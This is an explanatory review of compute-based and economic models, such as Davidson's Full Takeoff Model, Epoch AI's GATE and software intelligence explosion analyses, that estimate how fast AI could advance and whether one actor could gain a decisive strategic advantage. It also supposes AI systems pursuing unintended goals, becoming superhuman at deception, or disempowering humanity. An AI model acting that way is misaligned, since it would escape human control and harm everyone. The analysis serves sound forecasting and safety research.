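# Compute-based and economic models of when AI could give a small group decisive military or economic advantage

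## What these models estimate and the ideas they rest on

Several research groups have built quantitative models of how quickly AI could go from being a useful tool to outperforming people at nearly all intellectual work, and how far ahead that would put whoever got there first. Some models start from computing power and calculate how AI capability grows as developers buy more computing power and use it better. Others use the economics of growth to track the incomes of a leading country and its rivals once machines can do most of the work. Both kinds are motivated by the worry that a country, a company or a small group of people might emerge from this transition with power that nobody else could contest.

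The usual term for such a position is *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete ...", where "it" is the actor that holds them. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, starts from this definition. It considers the obvious military route and also an economic one, in which a country outgrows everyone else without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. RAND, an American policy research organisation, models a related condition called *decisive economic advantage*, in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance.

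Bostrom's definition concerns what the holder could do, whether or not it ever tries. What meets the definition can change over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the holder might have to be safe from every present and future attack. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make, which is very demanding in a world with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for racing to build superintelligent AI, argues that such an AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Most of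 the quantitative models calculate growth in capability or income, so a separate argument is needed to show that this growth would make domination possible.

### Who could hold the advantage

A state or a bloc of allied states could hold the advantage. A small group of people could also hold it if they commanded obedient AI systems and used them to take over a leading country. An AI system could even hold it for itself and pursue goals that its developers never intended. Bostrom's framework allows for all of these. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, lists the contenders in that framework as human beings, governments, emulated brains (software copies of a human brain) and computers.

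Experts who agree about the pace of AI can disagree completely about who would hold the power it creates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor to build superintelligence keeps it under control and gains overwhelming power over everyone else. In the "extinction doctrine", development goes about as fast and as far, but people lose control of the superintelligence. Nobody can tell from a growth curve which of these would happen. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) acknowledges that his framework can estimate when AI could automate a given share of work, but not when AI becomes superhuman at deception.

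### Lead, speed and gap

Estimating when a lead becomes decisive requires three quantities: the length of the lead, the speed of progress during it, and the capability gap that is enough to win.

Length and speed work together. Suppose that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months and that one developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. Its software is then twice as efficient. Now let progress run four times as fast, so that efficiency doubles every month and a half, and keep the lead at six months. Four doublings fit into the lead, and the developer's software is 16 times as efficient as its rival's. In general, if the lead is L, the ordinary doubling time is T and progress runs at s times the ordinary pace, then

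gap = 2^(s × L / T).

Because the speed sits in the exponent, the lead that a developer needs falls in proportion as progress accelerates. Say that a gap of 1,000 would be decisive, which is about ten doublings. At the ordinary pace the developer would have to be five years ahead. At four times the pace fifteen months would do, and at ten times the pace six months. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

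Much depends on how fast AI improves, which people argued about long before they modelled it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution as drawn-out as the Industrial Revolution, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the climb to superintelligence would take somewhere between a few hours and a few years. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defended the gradual view. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed economies and armies. As a test, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered that a precursor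 with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but have not built spaceships. Christiano thought the comparison weak, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness at every step. If Yudkowsky is right, one project may hold the only system that matters, whereas if Christiano is right, its rivals will have systems nearly as good.

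"Fast" and "slow" are poor labels for AI takeoff, and *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists them among the concepts that AI safety should rely on less. Progress can be gradual and still very fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski, a comparison made in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Writers also measure takeoff over different periods. Bostrom measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends when AI could automate all of them.

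Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could still win under Christiano's gradual picture, which had seemed to leave little room for that. Christiano's slogan was that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have been enough to win the world during the original. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910 in roughly nine cases out of ten. Dividing 30 years by 10 to 100 gives a decisive lead of 0.3 to 3 years. Technology companies often have leads of that size. Secrets can also last that long. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that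 a single project or AI would become able to gain a decisive advantage, even in a gradual takeoff, at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo's historical argument is a set of quick comparisons, and he says he is no historian. He also miscalculates when he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

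Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious flaw. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas that the leader has and its rivals lack, and the time the rivals need to catch up. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars along. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

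If shared discoveries speed everyone up fourfold and the developer with the six-month lead keeps the same stock of secrets, its rival needs only about six weeks to catch up, and the gap is still a factor of 2. The gap grows to a factor of 16 only if the lead stays six months long in calendar time. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether the acceleration comes from work inside the leading project or from research that everyone can use. *Diffusion*, the spread of a leader's technology to its rivals by copying, trade, publication, spying or theft, also limits the leader's advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if AI spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

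Kokotajlo still argues that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up. He also thinks that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could.

The size of the decisive gap is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, cites a rough estimate from Christiano that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it only about $10 trillion of output in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world if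 it can overpower the main armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a rich firm is more likely to have its assets seized than to succeed in seizing other people's.

History gives no clear threshold either. The same discussion covered Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men, helped by epidemics and many local allies. At the other extreme, a commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that control of more than half of world output would probably be enough for conquest by military force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the threshold as an open research question. It asks what level of intelligence would be needed, whether cyberattacks would suffice, and whether persuasion and propaganda could be enough without any attack.

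### The concepts the models share

The models are on firmer ground with speed, and most of them build their estimates from a few standard parts.

*Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the software of 2025 gets as much out of one arithmetical operation as the software of 2020 got out of ten, each operation counts as ten. Davidson splits the effective compute in the largest training run into three factors:

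effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. To calculate how long takeoff will last, a modeller can then estimate how much more effective compute the more capable AI requires, usually in *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten), and divide that by the estimated growth rate of effective compute. This method treats better algorithms as a substitute for more chips, so it has no natural way to account for an entirely new kind of AI.

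To estimate how fast software and chips improve, modellers use the *semi-endogenous growth model* from economics, in which research effort drives progress but each advance takes more effort than the one before. Suppose every doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. A team of fixed size that achieves the first doubling in one year would then need two years for the second and four for the third. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the team would have to double in size every year.

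AI could supply that extra research labour, but researchers also need chips for their experiments. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and chips carry equal weight in a laboratory, and the number of researchers grows 100-fold while the stock of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, research output rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding still more researchers would never take it past double its original level. Economists have many estimates of the elasticity for ordinary industries, but its value for AI research is disputed, and the value a modeller chooses can determine whether automation leads to explosive progress or stalls for lack of chips.

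Because the inputs are so uncertain, a single run of a model is not very informative. A *Monte Carlo simulation* runs the model thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a range that the modeller thinks plausible, and collects the results. If the distance is two to six orders of magnitude and the speed is half an order to one order a year, covering the distance takes between 2 and 12 years, and the simulation shows how often each duration comes up. The resulting spread reflects only the uncertainties that the modeller included. Davidson later used his own judgement to adjust his simulated results for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in training and deployment, which his model leaves out.

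In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the influential models lack independent validation and that forecasters have no record of resolved predictions to calibrate against. They advise officials to use the forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how probable it is.

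## The Full Takeoff Model: from training compute to full automation of cognitive work

In 2023 Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to estimate how long it will take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run the number of AI copies needed to replace everyone who does the task.

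Workers receive about half of the roughly $100 trillion the world economy produces each year. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value, so AI at the starting line, which can do 20% of cognitive tasks, could add roughly $10 trillion a year. He admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and at 50% it might already be transforming the world. The finishing line is AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, in enough copies to replace all human cognitive work.

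The model grew out of Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the human brain and evolution, to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. The possible answers vary enormously. She estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations in its first 30 years, whereas Davidson's median for training AGI is 10^36, a trillion times as many. Bio Anchors then projects how fast the computation that AGI requires will fall as algorithms improve, and how fast the largest training run (the computation that produces an AI model) will grow. AGI becomes possible when the largest training run reaches the amount required.

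In Bio Anchors, chips and algorithms improve at steady exponential rates. Davidson instead made both depend on research spending and let AI systems that fall short of AGI do some of the research, as he explains in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Together with larger training budgets, these changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. According to a later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI has improved since 2020 through growing compute, even though the Bio Anchors forecast was wrong.

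### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's *effective FLOP gap* is how much more effective compute developers need to train AGI, which can perform 100% of cognitive tasks, than to train AI that can perform only 20%. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

Nobody can measure this gap directly, so he estimated it from rough comparisons. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 operations. If AGI needs 10^36, the gap cannot exceed 11.5 orders of magnitude (his summary gives 7.5, which looks like a slip). He also doubted that AI could do 20% of tasks with 300 times more effective compute than the best AI at the time had used, which lowers the ceiling to nine. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as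 its predecessor, GPT-2, and anybody could try both and see the difference. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude.

Evidence from human brain size suggests a smaller gap. People with a 10% bigger brain score about five IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held over a much wider range, which Davidson calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points. That would easily be enough to go from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing all of it. An AI model ten times bigger needs about 100 times more training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.

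The brain comparison is weak because it puts intelligence on a single scale. AI can memorise vast amounts of text and never gets tired. Such advantages might let it automate a fifth of all tasks while it remains very bad at many others. The companion post points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. But the tasks within a job are interdependent, so an AI that can take over a fifth of the work without a lengthy reorganisation may already be nearly good enough to take over the whole job.

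Four orders of magnitude is therefore a compromise between conflicting arguments, and the result depends heavily on it. When Davidson varied his inputs one at a time, only the compute needed for AGI had a larger effect on the length of takeoff.

### Crossing the gap

Davidson estimates how many years it would take to cross the gap by forecasting the three factors of effective compute (software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent) and adding their growth rates. At first he leaves out any help from AI, as if developers used their ever better systems only for demonstrations.

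He expects investment to speed up once companies and governments realize what AI could be worth. He calls this point "wake up", and in the model it happens when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The three factors then grow as follows.

- **Software.** Historical data suggest that each doubling of all the money ever spent on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If that total grows by 25% a year, software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years.
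- **Computation per dollar.** Each doubling of total spending on chip research yields about five doublings of performance per dollar. The total responds slowly to a rise in annual budgets, however, so performance per dollar at first doubles only about every three years.
- **Dollars spent.** World spending on AI computation doubles about every three years. The largest training run can also take a growing share of the world's chips, until it reaches a limit.

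Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers devote a rising share of chips to a single training run, and by about 0.4 a year afterwards. If the gap is four orders, concentrating chips this way can cover roughly one. The other three take about eight years at 0.4 a year, so the average speed across the whole gap is 0.5 orders a year. A gap of two orders would take only two to three years, because concentrating chips would cover half of it.

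The full model includes bottlenecks that this simple version omits, which lengthen takeoff from eight years to about twelve. It also includes AI doing some of the work, which shortens takeoff to about five years.

To see why automation has such a large effect, suppose that AI takes over half of all the tasks in the economy. The people who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers. AI at least matches what people used to produce on the automated tasks, and output doubles. Since copies of an AI are plentiful, it can soon do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. How much that helps depends on how badly the remaining human work holds everything else back. Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck amounts to an elasticity of substitution of about two thirds, at which even unlimited AI labour raises output only another fourfold. Automating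 half of all tasks therefore raises output between two and eight times. More generally, if AI automates a share x of tasks, output grows by a factor between

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^3.

Automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% raises it by a factor of 4 to 64.

The same reasoning applies to research. AI that does half the tasks in chip design at least doubles the chip research done in a year, and the same holds for software. Better chips, better software and a richer economy with more to spend all make the next training run larger, and the resulting AI automates more tasks. Davidson also thinks AI research is easier to automate than the average job, partly because there is so much code to learn from. The companion post estimates that by the time AI can automate 20% of the economy, it might be doing 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and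 speeding that research up by a factor of about 1.8. If it does only 20% of those tasks, the factor is 1.3.

Some tasks need machines and buildings, which neither human nor AI thinking can replace. Davidson's summary estimates that unlimited AGI with no additional physical capital would raise world output only about sixfold, and the full *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold. Research on chips could speed up about 100-fold. The computing power available for experiments similarly limits software research. These figures are guesses, but they mean that a country or company with unlimited AI engineers would still have to build factories before it could turn its lead into weapons or goods.

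### What the simulations show

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. He rejected draws implying that AI at the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Rejecting these draws reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff further, to about three years. His adjustments for jumps and delays then made takeoffs of under a year more likely and lengthened the others.

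| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Simulated takeoff if AGI is easier to train (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

All the figures assume that full automation happens by 2100. The middle column lowers the median training requirement for AGI from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31, and every figure in it shows a faster takeoff. This is partly because the gap is only part of the distance between current AI and AGI, so a short distance limits how large the gap can be. Developers would also reach the 20% mark while their largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could then cross much of the gap quickly by using more chips.

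For a given difficulty of AGI, however, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to help with the research. When Davidson kept the difficulty fixed and shortened takeoff by two years, full automation came three years later than it otherwise would have. A world with a sudden takeoff may therefore have had more time to prepare for it.

Progress also accelerates sharply towards the end, which the average speed does not show. In the simulations, software efficiency typically doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. If a rival's software stays six months behind the leader's, the leader's software is only about 15% more efficient at the earlier pace, but almost six times as efficient at the later one. Most of the advantage from a fixed lead would therefore appear in the last year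 or two before full automation, when other countries and companies have the least time to react.

### From speed to power

The *Takeoff speeds report* briefly argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for advances in AI to spread around the world. Other things being equal, fewer actors would then matter, and one of them would be more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The argument is sensible, but it isn't part of the model, so the model can't be used to calculate how much the likelihood would increase.

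The model pools the world's chips, money and researchers and follows only the largest training run. Because it doesn't represent competing developers, it can't estimate how far ahead the leader would be. A three-year takeoff could leave one company alone at the frontier, or five companies there, each a few months behind the next. In terms of Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars on a motorway, the model gives the speed of the traffic but not the distance between the cars.

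The model also has no threshold for takeover. Davidson believes that by the time AI can replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently "if it wanted to", but this is his judgement, not something he calculated. The claim is about the AI's own power, which a company or government would gain only if the AI obeyed it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects AI to be capable of more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, so the danger might begin before full automation. It could also grow quickly afterwards. He thinks superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, mainly because of feedback in software research, which other modellers have studied on its own.

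The model also ignores delays in putting AI to use. If people keep AI under control, Davidson expects it to take about ten years to go from actually using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, because workers will resist, regulators will be careful, and many people will dislike letting machines make important decisions. He expects shorter delays inside AI laboratories, and competition may also shorten them in strategically important fields. A laboratory could then have far more powerful systems than economic statistics would suggest. Davidson thinks there is about a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

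Other omissions could move the result in either direction. The model leaves out training data, so takeoff would be slower if good data were scarce and faster if developers could quickly produce plenty of it. It treats progress as continuous, although Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress at around human-level ability. It also assumes that when AI takes over people's tasks, they move to other work immediately. Davidson set the growth of investment before and after "wake up" by hand, without modelling why people invest.

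### GATE: letting investment respond

Epoch AI, a research group that had programmed Davidson's model for him, addressed the investment problem in its own model. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, chip research and software research, and divides computing power between training better AI and running existing AI. The planner tries to maximize the value of the average household's consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. Spending on AI rises whenever the eventual gain justifies consuming less now.

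GATE keeps Davidson's effective FLOP gap. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and needs about 10^36.5 operations for all of them, a figure that comes from Bio Anchors. Automation begins to rise at around 10^30.5, which leaves six orders of magnitude to cross:

share of tasks automated = 10% + 90% × (orders of magnitude crossed / 6).

Every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. At that rate, going from 20% of tasks, where Davidson starts counting, to all of them takes a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute, compared with his best guess of four. Developers can also make up for using ten times less compute in training by letting the AI think for longer, which takes about 100 times more compute when it runs.

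The planner then assigns "digital workers" to the automated tasks. The number on each task is the computing power allocated to it divided by the computing power needed to match one human worker, which is a billion times greater for the hardest tasks than for the easiest. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the others. The cost of expanding the stock of chips rises steeply with the speed of the expansion, and about 30% of the stock wears out every year.

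In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), according to the post announcing it, investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the post appeared. Most of this investment comes before AI earns much, because the model's planner anticipates the payoff. Even with modest returns to research, the world gathers enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the world economy grows 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its usual 3%.

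If anything like this happened, the cost alone would keep out most competitors. A tenth of world output is about $11 trillion a year, more than any country except the United States and China produces. Even if keeping up with the leader cost only a tenth of that, few governments and hardly any companies could afford it.

The default results are not believable as forecasts, though. The planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, when actual spending on AI computing was about $200 billion. Epoch AI itself calls this immediate jump to 20% unrealistic and advises reading the results as a description of how the forces interact. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, highlighted another default result, 23% growth in the world economy in 2027. Part of the problem is that the model lets disembodied AI replace people at every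 task, whereas much real work would also require robots.

Three optional settings make GATE's planner less idealised. One reduces the returns to research, because a company that makes a discovery captures only part of its benefit. Another makes investors unsure whether AI will ever automate everything, and the third stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that with all three switched on, growth still becomes explosive around full automation. When AI has automated 40% of tasks, the world economy grows by 12% a year, as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. The acceleration therefore occurs even without a planner with perfect foresight, though it still depends on GATE's built-in assumption that enough compute will eventually automate every task.

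*GATE* includes the wider economy but holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI scientists in the model never invent a better battery or a cheaper drug. Its designers think this may make their growth estimates too low. They also warn that leaving out data, as Davidson does, could make the model predict automation too early.

The planner is the model's biggest limitation for studying who gains power. A single decision-maker who wants everybody to prosper has no rivals to outrun and no reason to hide a breakthrough or rush it into use. Epoch AI's paper lists competition between AI companies, and their decisions to delay or rush new systems, as things the model cannot represent. GATE also leaves out superintelligence. Once AI can do everything people can do, a bigger training run has nothing left to automate, so the model does not cover Bostrom's takeoff, which begins at that point.

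## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Davidson expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, mainly because AI would improve AI software. Making more chips takes factories and years of work, but a developer can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has. Modellers therefore study what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. If this cycle makes progress keep getting faster, it is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

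Such an explosion could happen inside a single company, where outsiders would struggle to observe it. The standard analysis is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson. They estimated that the chips needed to train a leading AI model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once it was trained, and they expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. At the time, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did research on AI software, and most of them weren't working at the frontier.

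The first AI that can do the whole job may need a lot of computation to run. If it has to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would soon reduce the computation needed. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and guess that automation could cut this to a month or two. After that, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder.

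### The condition for acceleration

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, twice as much research makes the software four times as efficient. Put the other way round, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the chips, so the work gets done twice as fast. Therefore

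time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2.

The time each doubling of software efficiency takes shrinks if 2^(1/r) is less than 2, which happens when r is greater than 1. So progress accelerates if each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

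Eth and Davidson illustrate this by measuring research in papers. A single AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the fading case (r is about 0.6), and 1.5 times as many in the accelerating case (r is about 1.7).

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, fading | Months, fading | Papers needed, accelerating | Months, accelerating |
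|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take almost 19 years in the fading case and seven and a half months in the accelerating case. If the accelerating case continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would stop the acceleration before then, though nobody knows how much earlier.

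The value of r also determines whether a leader's advantage grows or shrinks. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path, always two months behind. When the rival starts, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's in both cases. Four months later, it is more than five times as efficient in the accelerating case, but only about one and a half times as efficient in the fading case.

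A feedback loop that slows down over time can still produce fast progress at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think leading AI systems were already gaining roughly that much each year from chips, spending and software combined. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

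### Estimating r

Modellers can estimate r from the past work of human researchers, because its definition doesn't depend on who does the research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Image-recognition software, for example, doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), and 3.5 for programs that solve a basic type of logic problem.

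Eth and Davidson also give a rough estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures upwards. Most of the studies measure how much computation it takes to train an AI, so they leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools. They also miss software advances that give AI new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could lower the estimate of r by up to half, and they arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' supply of chips grew throughout the period the data cover and would not grow during a software intelligence explosion. The final range has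 the critical value of 1 in the middle, and the adjustments that produced it are judgements rather than measurements.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues against the whole method of inferring an explosion from historical growth rates. Some experiments depend on the results of others, so they have to be done in order. A field can absorb researchers added over many years more easily than a laboratory can absorb a million at once, so the historical figures may overstate what that million would achieve.

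Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what the chips allow. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should be just above human level. Developers will probably train the first fully capable AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that software could still become much more efficient.

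Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress the loop would produce before it reached that limit. Their simulation combines r with the initial speed-up from automating research and the distance to the limit. For r they used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of additional chips.

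The weakest part of the forecast is its estimate of the distance to the limit, which came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain and having others review their answers. In a later discussion, one of the two authors accepted that it was fair to say the simulation should use a much wider range and give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

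If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the available chips can run no more experiments than before, most of the researchers may have nothing useful to do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this objection with a model in which

rate of improvement = constant × A^φ × (research effort)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Research effort combines labour with computing power for experiments, and the elasticity of substitution between them determines what an explosion requires:

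- **Elasticity above 1.** Labour can replace experiments, and there is an explosion if φ + λ is greater than 1. This is Eth and Davidson's condition in another form, since their r equals λ / (1 − φ).
- **Elasticity of exactly 1.** Labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research. If that weight is one half, φ + λ/2 must be greater than 1.
- **Elasticity below 1.** The chips put a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ itself to be greater than 1.

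If φ were greater than 1, ideas would get easier to find as software improved, and a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in practice a software intelligence explosion needs an elasticity of at least 1.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If the companies responded by using far more computation per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold.

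They then tried a second version that replaced raw computation with the number of experiments a company could afford to run at the scale of a leading model. Experiments may have to grow along with the leading models, because a technique that works on a small model can fail on a large one. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

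An invented example shows how the same data can give opposite answers. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a laboratory with a constant staff buys 100 times as much computation for research. Use has risen a hundredfold while the price has fallen tenfold, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the laboratory's biggest model has also become 100 times as large. An experiment at the scale of the biggest model now costs ten times as much as it did, and the laboratory runs the same number as before. It hasn't replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

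The near-zero estimate is uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computation each company used for research. They instead relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of leading-size experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the estimate badly wrong.

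The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it is based on 27 observations and falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of computation is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

One of Eth and Davidson's replies to the chip shortage is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds if researchers keep experimenting on models of the same capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the leading model improves as fast as the software does, the number of experiments the chips can run at its level stays the same.

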